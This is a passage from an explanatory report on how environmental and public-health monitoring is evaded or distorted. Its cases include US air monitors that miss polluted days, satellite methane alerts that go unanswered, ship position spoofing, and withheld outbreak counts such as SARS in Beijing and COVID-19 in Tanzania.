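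The 10% rise in public warnings on monitored days comes from a database of 6,232 warning episodes in 346 areas between 2004 and 2013. Local agencies issue these warnings when they expect unhealthy air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou estimated that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the episodes. The warnings had some effect. Traffic fell by 1.5% to 3%, and the pollution gap was 5% to 7% in six-day cycles that included a warning.

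Agencies have discretion over when to warn, and Zou found the pattern more often in states that had previously received and contested nonattainment labels. But the result is an average over thousands of decisions, so it doesn't show which 100 warnings the schedule influenced. The forecast may also have justified each of them. A warning on a polluted day is good for public health whether or not a monitor is running, and the complaint is that agencies were less ready to issue one on the five days when the monitor was off.

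### Missing data on polluted days

Zou's study found that pollution changed in response to monitoring, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined whether monitoring also changes in response to pollution.

A monitor on the roof of a fire station in Jersey City, New Jersey, collected no data from 6 to 18 September 2013, its longest gap in the decade since its installation. On 9 September, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge and kept them closed for five days, causing a traffic jam. They called it a traffic study, but it was later found to be political retribution. An EPA investigation blamed the missing data on an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the traffic jam, which is consistent with a malfunction but also with someone knowing about the closures in advance.

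Mu and colleagues tested whether the monitor tended to miss polluted days in general, without trying to settle what happened that week. They used the local government's pollution alerts to identify when it expected bad air. Jersey City had 21 alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days, but this fell by almost 29 percentage points on the day of an alert and the day before, a relative drop of 33%.

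With only 21 alerts, this could have been due to chance. To check, Mu and colleagues assigned 21 imaginary alerts to random dates 5,000 times, each time comparing the week around each alert with calmer periods before and after it. Only 1.4% of the random sets produced a change as large as the one around the real alerts.

Missing polluted days can lower a monitor's average without breaking EPA's data requirements. A monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled data in each quarter, and EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates the average. In effect, it assumes they were like the days with data. Suppose a quarter has 80 days at 8 micrograms per cubic meter and 10 days at 20. The true average is 9.3, above the current annual limit of 9.0. If the 10 polluted days are missing, the average is 8.0, and the monitor has still produced 89% of its data.

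Missing more than 25% of its data would not help a county in violation, because EPA can find a violation from as few as 11 days of data in a quarter. Whether missing data helps the county depends on which days are missing.

Mu and colleagues then applied the test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. The monitors covered six pollutants, and all were supposed to measure every day. The test flagged 11.7% of them, whereas chance alone would flag about 5%. That is roughly 90 more monitors than expected, though no one can say for certain which ones they are. The excess came from monitors that lost data around alerts. The other monitors showed no change at those times.

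Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors. In the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, while Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flagged ones. It is not obvious why faulty equipment would cluster like this, but the policy of a state or local agency could explain it. Within the same state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be flagged if its county was in nonattainment.

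Mu and colleagues estimated fine-particle levels on the missing days in two ways, using other monitors within 20 miles and a model that uses satellite data. The two methods gave similar results. At flagged monitors, about 23% of the missing days would have been above 15 micrograms and 2.7% above 35, the limit for a daily average. At the other monitors, estimated levels on missing days were similar to those on ordinary days.

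They also estimate the harm from the lost data at 7.6 avoidable deaths and $67 million per flagged monitor per year. This estimate deserves less confidence than the rest because it assumes that recording the missing days would have put more counties into nonattainment, that nonattainment would have cleaned the air, and that cleaner air would have saved lives at the rate found in an earlier study. The first assumption is based on a correlation.

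#### The maintenance explanation

Mu and colleagues presented their results to a senior scientist and a statistician at the EPA, who suggested an innocent explanation. Local agencies might take a monitor offline for maintenance when they expect a pollution episode, so that it is in good condition when the episode arrives. Mu and colleagues replied that this doesn't fit the data, because the monitors were still offline when pollution peaked.

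The reply is good, but it does not establish a motive, because a well-meaning agency can also schedule maintenance badly. The link with nonattainment and the finding that flagged particle monitors produced less data in more polluted years generally both make the innocent explanation less likely. However, counties with dirty air probably issue more alerts, which would make a pattern easier to detect there.

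Other explanations for the missing data are less convincing. Official monitors have to work at concentrations far above those normally found in the United States, so smog should not overwhelm them. Mu and colleagues also trained several models to predict missing days from the weather, and none did better than always guessing that the data would be there.

The EPA specialists agreed that it was worth telling local agencies when their data looked unlike other agencies' data, but said that such a difference did not mean an agency had done anything wrong. Mu and colleagues got the impression that federal regulators worry much less about state and local governments than about companies. The convictions in Xi'an and Linfen are a reason to worry about governments too, although US officials don't face the same career pressures as Chinese officials.

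### Law, frequency and proof

Making an instrument give a false reading is usually illegal, though the offence varies. Volkswagen broke a specific ban on devices that defeat emission controls, and it also lied to regulators. Chinese prosecutors used a computer crime law against tampering. Southern Water faced penalties from Ofwat for misreporting and was prosecuted in a criminal court for its sewage discharges.

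Cutting pollution on a monitored day is legal, and so is issuing a justified warning. Missing data within the 25% allowance also complies with EPA's completeness rule. A deliberate shutdown might still be a crime, because the Clean Air Act prohibits knowingly tampering with a required monitoring device. But a prosecutor would have to show that someone switched off the monitor to hide pollution, and neither study attempts to show this about any individual.

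Nobody knows how often people falsify readings outright, because the few convictions exclude any falsification that went undetected. The evidence on true but misleading readings is broader, because researchers could test hundreds of sites at once, including ones nobody suspected. It suggests that the behaviour is common enough to matter but far from universal. Zou's average gap was small and came mostly from counties near the limit, and most of the monitors that Mu and colleagues tested looked normal.

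False readings are easier to prove against a particular person than suspicious gaps in the data. A blocked inlet or a piece of software is physical evidence, and investigators can ask who put it there. They may still need help from insiders. Volkswagen's regulators had strong test results for more than a year before its engineers confessed. For the US air network, the schedule, the alerts and the gaps in the data are all public, so an outsider can find a suspicious pattern without anyone's cooperation, but can't tell from the pattern who caused it or why.

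A regulator can respond to a pattern by removing the opportunity for it, without having to prove intent. More frequent measurement seems to help with the behaviour Zou found. Around sites that measured one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Random dates would help in theory, but filter sampling needs staff on site, so local agencies would have to know the dates in advance and might pass them on. Continuous monitors avoid that problem, although Zou calculated that, at the pace of conversion at the time, the fine-particle network would not become fully continuous until 2035.

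Requiring continuous measurement would not fix the gaps Mu and colleagues found, since all the monitors they tested were already supposed to run every day. They proposed that the EPA fill in missing days, which it now ignores, with estimates from nearby monitors or satellite data. The estimates would be imperfect, but a county could no longer improve its average by losing data from its worst days, and a large difference between the estimates and the recorded data would give the EPA a reason to investigate.

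## What can satellites check, and what do they miss?

Satellites can provide an independent source of data, as they did in Zou's study of US air monitors. But satellite data also has gaps, and satellites often measure something slightly different from what the regulator wants to measure.

### How a satellite measures methane

Methane, the main component of natural gas, absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. Sunlight passes through the air, reflects off the ground and returns to the satellite. If it crosses a methane plume on the way, less light arrives at those wavelengths, while neighbouring wavelengths lose very little. The more light is missing, the more methane there is above that patch of ground.

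Some soils and buildings are also dark at these wavelengths, so analysts compare the image with an earlier one of the same place. A new dark streak that starts at a well and stretches downwind is probably a plume.

This gives a mass of gas, but methane limits are usually in tonnes per hour, so analysts also need the wind speed. Suppose a plume is 3 km long and contains one tonne of extra methane. If the wind blows at 15 km/h, gas takes 0.2 hours to cross the plume, so the source must be releasing about 5 tonnes an hour. If the wind was 12 km/h instead, the rate would be about 4 tonnes an hour. The wind speed usually comes from a weather model, not a measurement at the site, so when the estimated rate is close to a threshold, the true rate could be on either side of it.

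Two public satellite programmes, Europe's Sentinel-2 and the US Landsat, provide much of the satellite monitoring of methane. Together they photograph most places about every two days (the revisit time). Each pixel covers 20 to 30 metres of ground, a resolution sharp enough to trace a plume to one facility. Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues (2025), who built the AI model that searches these images for the UN, report in *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* that the satellites can detect releases above about one tonne an hour.

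Detection falls off gradually around that limit. Researchers at Stanford University tested it in 2021 and 2022 by releasing methane at known rates as the satellites passed over. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues later ran their model on the images. It found every release above 3 tonnes an hour but only 5 of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes, and it raised no false alarms on the six images without a release. The tests included only 17 releases, so at most four were above 3 tonnes an hour. They show that the method works on large plumes under good conditions, but they are too few to establish how often it misses them.

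Clouds block the sunlight, so an overcast site can go unobserved for much longer than two days. Water reflects little infrared light, so offshore platforms are harder to check. The UN's model needed separate training for them.

Each image also captures a single moment. If a release lasts three hours and starts at a random time, an image every 48 hours has about a 6% chance of catching it, even under a clear sky. A leak that continues for a month would appear in about 15 images. Such satellites are therefore good at finding large, persistent leaks but poor at measuring a site's total annual emissions.

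### The UN's alert system

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) in 2023. It draws on 35 satellite instruments, according to *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026). Some instruments cover the whole globe at low resolution and show where to look, while others are sharp enough to identify a facility.

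Every morning the AI model processes new Sentinel-2 and Landsat images of about 3,800 sites. After confirming a plume, an analyst has to work out who probably owns the facility, because no complete register of owners exists. UNEP then sends the government and the operator a report with a picture of the plume, its location, the estimated emission rate and the number of earlier detections there. It aims to do this within 15 days of the image.

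By June 2026 MARS had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries, according to UNEP (2026). By November UNEP had confirmed that 46 major sources in 13 countries had been dealt with, five of them since June, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

The best-known case is a gas disposal facility at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria, which had been leaking since at least 1999. UNEP began sending satellite alerts about it in June 2024 and trained Algerian officials to respond to them. The emissions stopped on 14 October, which Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate prevented 27,500 tonnes of methane emissions a year. Algerian officials and the operator confirmed that they had acted because of the alerts. Later satellite images showed no plume, so the repair could be checked without relying on the operator's account.

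### Alerts that nobody answers

UNEP reported in June 2026 that only 13% of alerts received a response. A response means that someone investigated and sent information back, even if they repaired nothing.

UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* put the share at about 1% for the first 1,200 alerts. It has risen since then, and most of the rise came in a single year. Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025) reports that the share had already reached 12% by October 2025. UNEP now wants countries to reach 80% by 2030, and ten have done so.

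Countries' response rates to alerts vary widely. In 2025 UNEP alerted the United States to 350 sources, more than any other country, and the US response rate was 2%, the lowest of all. Turkmenistan, which has many of the world's largest oil and gas leaks, answered 21% of its alerts. Baker reported that Argentina, Mexico and Brazil answered every alert.

A trigger rule fails when operators ignore its alerts, just as it fails when readings are false. Gas can keep escaping even when the satellite is accurate and the analyst identifies the right facility. An operator who can ignore an alert without penalty has no reason to falsify data, because G in the deterrence condition is close to zero. The absence of known tampering with methane satellites is therefore weak evidence that they would resist tampering under a rule with real penalties.

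MARS can't compel anyone to act on its alerts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) and UNEP wrote a five-step procedure for governments, with deadlines of 30, 60 or 90 days depending on how large and persistent the source is. But the procedure is voluntary, and the IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* recommends that governments give their officials clear legal authority to make operators respond and fix the problem.

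The United States had planned something closer to a true trigger rule. Under EPA's Super-Emitter Program, approved outside groups could report releases of at least 100 kg an hour, which the operator would then have to investigate. The agency postponed the programme in July 2025 (EPA, *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance*, 2025). Its threshold is a tenth of the smallest release that Sentinel-2 and Landsat can detect, so the outside groups would have needed more sensitive satellites or aircraft.

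The 13% figure does not mean that operators are neglecting 87% of all leaks. UNEP has said that some countries lack the technical capacity to respond, according to New Energy World. Many plumes may also not need a repair. By early 2026, the MARS team had notified operators and governments of more than 1,500 sources and had been told the cause at just over 170. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the plumes to permitted, short events such as planned maintenance and emergency releases. However, the operators and governments reported these causes themselves, and those with embarrassing leaks may have been less likely to reply.

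### Do enclosed combustors hide flaring?

Oil companies often burn gas that they can't sell. An ordinary flare burns in the open, where a satellite instrument called VIIRS can detect its heat and light. The World Bank uses VIIRS data to track progress towards its goal of ending routine flaring by 2030. An enclosed combustor burns the gas inside a chamber, where VIIRS can't detect the flame.

In 2024 the Guardian published an investigation by the journalist Tom Brown and the data scientist Christina Last, who looked for flares that had vanished from the VIIRS database. *Oil and gas conceals emissions*, an account by Journalismfund Europe, which funded the work, reports that they found dozens, and that enclosed combustors appeared to have replaced the old flares at sites in the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway. At one US site, whose owner had told the Guardian it had eliminated flaring,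 a gas-imaging camera showed heat and otherwise invisible pollutants coming from the device.

The investigation made a good case that a falling flare count can mislead, but it did not show that companies bought the equipment to avoid satellites, and companies gave other reasons. The chemicals company Ineos said its device was quieter and less bright for people living nearby. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal said it wanted to keep the flare from being visible at a distance at night, and that the device burned all of the gas, according to e-mc2.gr's *New Big Oil Tech Masks Climate-Busting Methane Flares from Satellites* (2024). Both companies were open about wanting to make the flame less visible, but to neighbours rather than to satellites.

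Air pollution rules give companies another reason to enclose their flares. An open flare in a strong wind can leave some methane unburned, and an enclosed flame burns more completely. Colorado, one of the states the journalists examined, requires operators to control 95% of certain emissions from storage tanks or send them to an enclosed device with 98% efficiency, according to the IEA. The state classes these devices as pollution control equipment and, in a 2021 document from the Colorado Secretary of State, proposed stricter performance tests for them.

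The best evidence on intent comes from western Canada, where companies have to report how much gas they flare. Seymour, Xie and Kang (2025), in *Global gas flaring volumes may be underestimated*, compared those reports with VIIRS satellite data for 2012 to 2023. The companies reported about 2.3 times as much flaring as the satellite data suggested. If they had been using enclosed combustors to hide flaring, they would have had little reason to report the gas to the government.

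Seymour and colleagues estimated that VIIRS missed about 17% of reported flaring because of enclosed combustors, which is roughly 30% of the gap between the reported and VIIRS totals. Small and medium-sized open flares seem to account for most of the rest. For the flares VIIRS detected, the totals agreed to within about 8%, although the two figures for a single flare could differ by a factor of ten.

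Canadian companies may behave differently from companies in places with weaker reporting rules, so this doesn't rule out evasion elsewhere. No published company document shows an intention to evade satellites. Without one, a vanished flare could mean that a company was avoiding detection, complying with the law or trying to stop neighbours from complaining. Requiring companies to meter the gas they burn would fix the measurement whatever the reason. Recent US rules already include requirements to monitor or sample the gas going to flares and enclosed devices, according to the Federal Register's *Reconsideration of Standards of Performance for New, Reconstructed, and Modified Sources* (2026).

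The combustors have also caused some confusion about methane monitoring in general. They hide a flame, but MARS does not monitor flames. If a combustor works badly and releases a large amount of unburned methane, a satellite that measures the infrared light absorbed by methane can still detect the plume.

### Small clearings in the Amazon

Brazil may be an earlier case of people adapting to a satellite's limits. In 2004 its space agency began sending deforestation alerts to environmental police, who could fine landowners and seize equipment. The alerts covered only clearings larger than 25 hectares. The official deforestation figures came from a separate annual survey that covered clearings down to 6.25 hectares. Those figures fell sharply over the following years.

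Richards, Arima and colleagues (2017), in *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?*, compared the official figures with a global map of tree loss with no such minimum, and with satellite records of fires. The sources broadly agreed until about 2008, when Brazil tightened enforcement, and then diverged. Between 2008 and 2012 the official figures left out roughly 9,000 square kilometres of forest loss, an area the size of Puerto Rico. Richards and colleagues argued that policing with the monitoring system had encouraged landowners to clear forest in places and ways it did not record.

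They called their evidence suggestive, and they had good reason to be cautious. The official survey counts only the clear-cutting of old-growth forest, while the global map also includes losses of regrown forest, plantations and some burned areas, so part of the 9,000 square kilometres was never supposed to be in the official figures. The difference in definitions would not by itself explain why the gap opened when it did, but a change in the kind of forest being lost could.

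Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia*, studied the size of clearings across the Amazon. From 2001–2007 to 2008–2014, the number of new clearings above 50 hectares fell by 46%, while the number below one hectare rose by 34%. Effective enforcement against large landowners could explain the fall. The fall would raise the share of small clearings even if nobody changed their methods, but it can't explain why their number rose.

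Avoidance does not explain the rise very well. A landowner trying to stay below a 25-hectare minimum could clear 20 hectares at a time and would not need to stop at one. Clearings that small look more like the work of poor farmers planting crops. Forest loss also shifted towards Peru and Bolivia, where Brazil's police have no power. A cluster of clearings just under 25 or 6.25 hectares, on large properties and only on the Brazilian side of the border, would be much stronger evidence of avoidance.

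If landowners did respond to the minimum, the remedy is to lower it. In 2015, Brazil introduced alerts that use sharper images and record clearings of a few hectares.

### Checking what Chinese power plants reported

In the Amazon, researchers used one satellite product to check another. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO₂ emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) used satellite data to check the plants' own instruments.

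In July 2014 China tightened its limits on how much sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs and causes acid rain, existing coal power plants could emit. The new limit was 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust in most of the country and 50 in "key regions" with large populations and severe pollution. The plants owned and ran the automatic instruments that measured the exhaust in their chimneys and sent the data to the authorities.

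In the chimney data, sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by 13.9% when the limits took effect. Karplus and colleagues compared this with measurements from a NASA satellite, which detects the gas by the ultraviolet light it absorbs. Where the limit was 200 milligrams, the satellite also showed a fall. In the key regions, the plants reported a larger improvement, but the satellite data did not confirm it.

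The deterrence condition predicts this pattern. Reaching 50 milligrams costs more than reaching 200, so plants in the key regions had more to gain from false readings. If the satellite had been too crude to detect the change in those regions, it should also have had trouble detecting the smaller improvement reported in the other regions.

But the comparison can't prove that a particular plant falsified its data. The satellite's pixels are more than ten kilometres across and include sulphur dioxide from steel mills, factories and household stoves. Key regions have many of these sources, which could have masked a real improvement at the power plants. The satellite also measures gas in the atmosphere, whereas the limit applies to its concentration in the exhaust, so a plant that cleaned its exhaust but burned more coal could meet the limit while emitting nearly as much as before. A regulator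 could still use a mismatch to decide where to send inspectors, who can examine the instrument itself.

### False ship positions

The satellites discussed so far measured light from the ground or the air, and nobody on the ground supplied the data. Satellites that track ships only relay what the ships transmit, so the monitoring is not independent, although it looks it. Large ships must carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, mainly to prevent collisions. Satellites and coastal stations pick up the broadcasts, and governments, insurers and researchers use them to look for illegal fishing and breaches of sanctions.

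Ship tracking is also the area of remote monitoring with the best-documented spoofing. In 2023 the New York Times reported that the oil tanker Cathay Phoenix had broadcast a position off Japan while satellite photographs showed it loading oil at the Russian port of Kozmino. Western countries had a trigger rule that forbade their companies to insure shipments of Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel, and oil from Kozmino was selling for more than that. The tanker had American insurance, which a false position could help it keep.

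Outsiders can fake a ship's position too. In June 2021, tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing up to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, while live webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa, about 300 km away. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who works with the monitoring group Global Fishing Watch, then found false tracks for nearly 100 warships from several navies. Nobody has established who created them. A rule that penalised ships for entering a forbidden area would have punished the ships instead of whoever faked their tracks.

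In each of these cases a camera exposed the false position because it did not depend on the broadcast. Radar satellites can do the same at night and through cloud. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) matched radar images with ship broadcasts and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Most of these vessels are probably not deceiving anyone, since many countries don't require fishing vessels to broadcast. But a regulator relying on broadcasts alone would still miss most of the fleet, so missing positions are a bigger problem than false ones.

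### The loss of MethaneSAT

An independent channel can also stop working. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group, launched the methane satellite MethaneSAT in March 2024 at a cost of about $88 million. It filled a gap between instruments that find single large leaks and those that map whole continents coarsely. It scanned an area about 200 km wide with high sensitivity, so it could estimate an oil field's total emissions, including many small leaks that Sentinel-2 and Landsat can't detect individually.

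Controllers lost contact with the satellite on 20 June 2025, after about 15 months in orbit. The group soon announced that the satellite had lost power and probably could not be recovered.

MARS kept running because it uses many instruments, and UNEP plans to add more, including data from the Carbon Mapper satellites. But these instruments mostly find large single sources. A regulator that capped an oil field's total emissions and relied on MethaneSAT to measure them would have suddenly lost those measurements. It would then have had to suspend the rule or go back to the companies' own figures until someone launched a replacement.

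## How have outbreak data been withheld or distorted?

Satellites cannot count sick people, so a health ministry learns of an infection only if the patient seeks care, a clinic tests them, the laboratory gets the right result and someone reports it. Officials then add up the reports. A case can be lost at any of these steps, and the government that publishes the total often runs most of them.

Suppose a virus infects 10,000 people in a month and 4,000 of them see a doctor. If doctors test a quarter of those patients and the test detects 90% of infections, laboratories find 900 cases. If clinics pass on 90% of those results, the official count is 810. If doctors test half their patients instead, the count doubles to 1,620, although no more people are ill. Whether the count reaches a trigger set at 1,000 cases therefore depends on the amount of testing as well as the number of infections, and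 a government could keep the count low by limiting testing, without altering any results.

The accuracy of official death counts also depends on how much a country tests, as Simonsen and Viboud (2021) pointed out in *A comprehensive look at the COVID-19 pandemic death toll*.

### Beijing's SARS patients

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, began spreading in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. Under Chinese secrecy rules, any outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry announced it. Investigators marked their report of 27 January "top secret", and no official authorized to open it was available for three days, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). The secrecy also kept Guangdong from warning other provinces, so doctors in Beijing knew little about the disease when a military hospital there admitted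 its first SARS patient on 2 March.

Beijing officials then hid the scale of the epidemic from the national leadership and the public because they feared disturbing the annual session of the National People's Congress. On 3 April the health minister put the city's total at 12 cases. Six days later a vice minister raised it to 22. The same day Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, said he knew of at least 120 cases at three military hospitals, according to the Hoover Institution. PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003) gave the official count as 19 and Jiang's as 106. In both accounts, the official count left out more than 80% of the cases Jiang knew about.

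One hospital had 31 infected staff driven around Beijing in ambulances while WHO experts visited, according to Time's *Regional Affair*. On 20 April 2003 the health ministry admitted to 339 SARS cases in the city, up from 37 earlier that week, and the Communist Party removed the health minister and the mayor from their party posts. The total reached 448 the next day, according to CIDRAP's *Chinese SARS numbers soar with disclosure of Beijing cases* (2003).

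The ministry denied a cover-up. The Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials* reports its explanation that doctors had only just confirmed many suspected cases and that Beijing's hospitals answered to different authorities that didn't share statistics. This was partly true, since the army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures from the ministry until mid-April. But poor coordination doesn't explain the ambulances, and the ministry had earlier insisted that its count included the military hospitals.

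The government then started punishing concealment, and by the end of May it had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials for a slack response to the epidemic. This raised F in the deterrence condition. But local officials also had to sign pledges that made them personally responsible for SARS cases in their area, which raised G, what they stood to lose by reporting honestly. The Institute of Medicine volume describes manipulation as a serious problem even after the crackdown. Reported cases fell soon after senior leaders demanded fewer cases.

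### The duty to notify WHO

At the time of SARS, the International Health Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005. A country must now notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may become an international emergency. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always qualify. Officials must also report any other event that they judge to meet at least two of four criteria: it seriously affects health, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

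Unlike the limit on fine particles, this requires the country to make the judgement itself, often before it has reliable numbers. The regulations partly compensate by letting WHO use unofficial sources, such as news reports and doctors. WHO must ask the government to verify these reports, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government won't cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share the information with other countries. Under these rules, WHO could have formally asked Beijing to verify Jiang's statement.

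The latest amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher alert level, "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the regulations. The committee has no power to punish, and the regulations still set no fine for notifying late or not at all. Amendments bind every member that doesn't object in time, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. The United States and a few others rejected the latest ones, mainly citing national sovereignty.

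### Tanzania's missing numbers

The duty to notify had little effect when Tanzania stopped publishing COVID-19 figures after April 2020, leaving its total at 509 cases and 21 deaths. President John Magufuli disputed the tests and said that samples from a goat and a pawpaw had come back positive. Tanzania's count would have been far too low even if it had kept publishing, because it tested so few people. *People Will Continue to Suffer If the Virus Is Around* reports that it had carried out 652 tests by late May, compared with 82,271 in Uganda and 59,620 in Kenya. If the case and test figures are both right, more than three-quarters of Tanzania's tests were positive, so it was probably testing only people who were very likely to have the disease.

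Other countries' border tests provided some independent evidence. In February 2021, WHO (2021) said that Tanzanian travellers had tested positive abroad and that it had received no information about the government's response. WHO could do little more than repeat its request for data.

Magufuli died the following month. A committee of experts advised his successor, Samia Suluhu Hassan, to resume reporting, according to Devex, and she announced new figures on 28 June. A few days earlier, the deputy health minister had said that the statistics had "always been there", according to The EastAfrican's *Tanzania kept Covid-19 data all along, says deputy minister* (2021). If that is true, the government had been withholding data, although figures based on so little testing would have shown only a fraction of the epidemic.

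Unofficial sources were more useful in January 2025, after several people in north-western Tanzania had died of what looked like Marburg, a virus related to Ebola. WHO received reports from inside the country on 10 January and alerted other governments three days later (WHO, 2025). The health minister then announced that all tests up to 15 January had been negative (Etyang, 2025, *Tanzania denies Marburg outbreak reports*). On 20 January the president confirmed one case. The final count was ten cases, all fatal, and eight of those people had died before the confirmation.

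The minister's statement may have been literally accurate. Another 25 suspected cases had tested negative by 20 January, and 90 more tested negative over the next three weeks. Laboratories confirmed only two of the ten cases, and WHO lists the other eight as probable. A ministry can report real negative results and still give a false picture if the most likely cases died before anyone could confirm them. No public evidence shows whether the minister knew this.

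The denial lasted less than a week. According to WHO (2025), the first known patient had fallen ill on 9 December, a month before the reports reached WHO, so slow detection caused a longer delay than the denial.

### Travel bans after Omicron

A government that reports quickly may suffer for it. On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron, which its scientists had found by sequencing virus samples. Within two days Britain had suspended flights from six southern African countries and the United States had announced a ban on most travellers from eight. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing.

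Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The United States did not extend its travel ban to the Netherlands, but kept it in place for southern Africa until the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely in the United States.

Here G is the tourism and trade that a country loses by reporting first. If it waits, another country may find the variant and take the blame, and the regulations impose no penalty for waiting. Governments defended the bans as a way to gain time, and a short delay in a variant's spread can help while scientists work out how dangerous it is. But the bans fell on the countries that had reported the variant, while countries that sequenced fewer samples could have had just as many cases without knowing.

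South Africa kept publishing its data, but one episode can't show whether the bans made other governments more reluctant to report. In 2003, travel warnings had encouraged disclosure. WHO advised against visiting Hong Kong and Guangdong after the outbreak became known, and the Institute of Medicine volume lists foreign pressure among the reasons China eventually disclosed its cases.

### New York's nursing homes

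New York officials gave a misleading count of COVID-19 deaths among nursing home residents by leaving out those who fell ill in a home and died in hospital. A January 2021 report by the state's attorney general found that this had led the state to undercount the deaths by as much as 50%, according to ProPublica. The official figure at the time was about 8,400.

The health commissioner, Howard Zucker, objected to the word "undercount". He said the department had always made clear that it counted deaths by where they happened, and that the state's overall total was correct. But according to AARP, he acknowledged that more than 3,800 residents had died in hospitals. Adding them brings the count of resident deaths to about 12,200, so the published figure had left out nearly a third.

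The state's count of nursing home deaths excluded residents who died in hospitals. This was selective reporting, because each death it did count was real and recorded in the right place. The exclusion mattered because critics blamed deaths in the homes on a March 2020 state order not to turn patients away solely because they had COVID-19, and the lower count made the outcome look better.

A 2022 state audit concluded that the health department had presented data in ways that misled the public and had failed to account for about 4,100 deaths over nearly ten months. A spokesperson for former governor Andrew Cuomo replied that the hospital deaths had been public since January 2021 and suggested that the audit was political, according to CBS News' *Cuomo administration underreported COVID nursing home deaths by thousands, audit says*. By December 2023 the department had fully carried out only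 one of the four recommendations the audit made to it, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Use, Collection, and Reporting of Infection Control Data (Follow-Up)* (2023).

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds tied payouts to outbreak numbers. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the bank wanted funds to reach poor countries quickly in the next emergency. In 2017 it sold bonds that paid investors high interest, but investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain criteria. The bank also bought similar cover from insurance companies.

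For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially.

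The 12-week rule alone prevented any payment before late March, counting from 31 December 2019, when WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan. COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March, but the calculation also needed the following week's data. AIR Worldwide, the firm that did the calculation, therefore reported the result only in mid-April. On 27 April the fund's steering body allocated $195.84 million among 64 countries.

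The payout of about $195.84 million was the maximum for a coronavirus, although the total cover was $425 million. The riskier class of bonds and insurance was worth $150 million and paid out in full. The other class was worth $275 million but was mainly meant for influenza, and only a sixth of it, about $45.84 million, covered coronaviruses.

Felix Stein, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, called the payouts from the World Bank's pandemic bonds "too expensive, too slow and too small" in a Gulf Times report. The riskier bonds paid investors a premium of 11.5%, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The insurance had paid nothing during the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because almost all the deaths were in one country.

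The World Bank has a reasonable reply to some of this. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the insurance paid out $195.84 million. A separate cash fund with no rigid trigger had already provided $61.4 million for Ebola in Congo. Investors also charge more for the risk if the payout conditions are open to dispute. However, the insurance paid only $1.83 for each dollar of premium, even though a pandemic of the kind it covered arrived within three years.

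The bank also argued that the money came early, since the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions. Their cases grew more than sevenfold during the calculation and paperwork, reaching 35,195 by 24 April, three days before the allocation (World Bank, 2020). The last of the money did not reach the countries until September.

AIR Worldwide's calculations were independent of the bank and the investors, but they relied on WHO data, which governments supply. A poor country with few tests could have an epidemic without contributing to the trigger, and reported cases also helped determine each country's share of the money. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

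### Counting deaths from all causes

Officials usually register a death even if nobody tested for the virus. Excess mortality, the number of deaths beyond those expected without the epidemic, can therefore reveal deaths missing from the official count.

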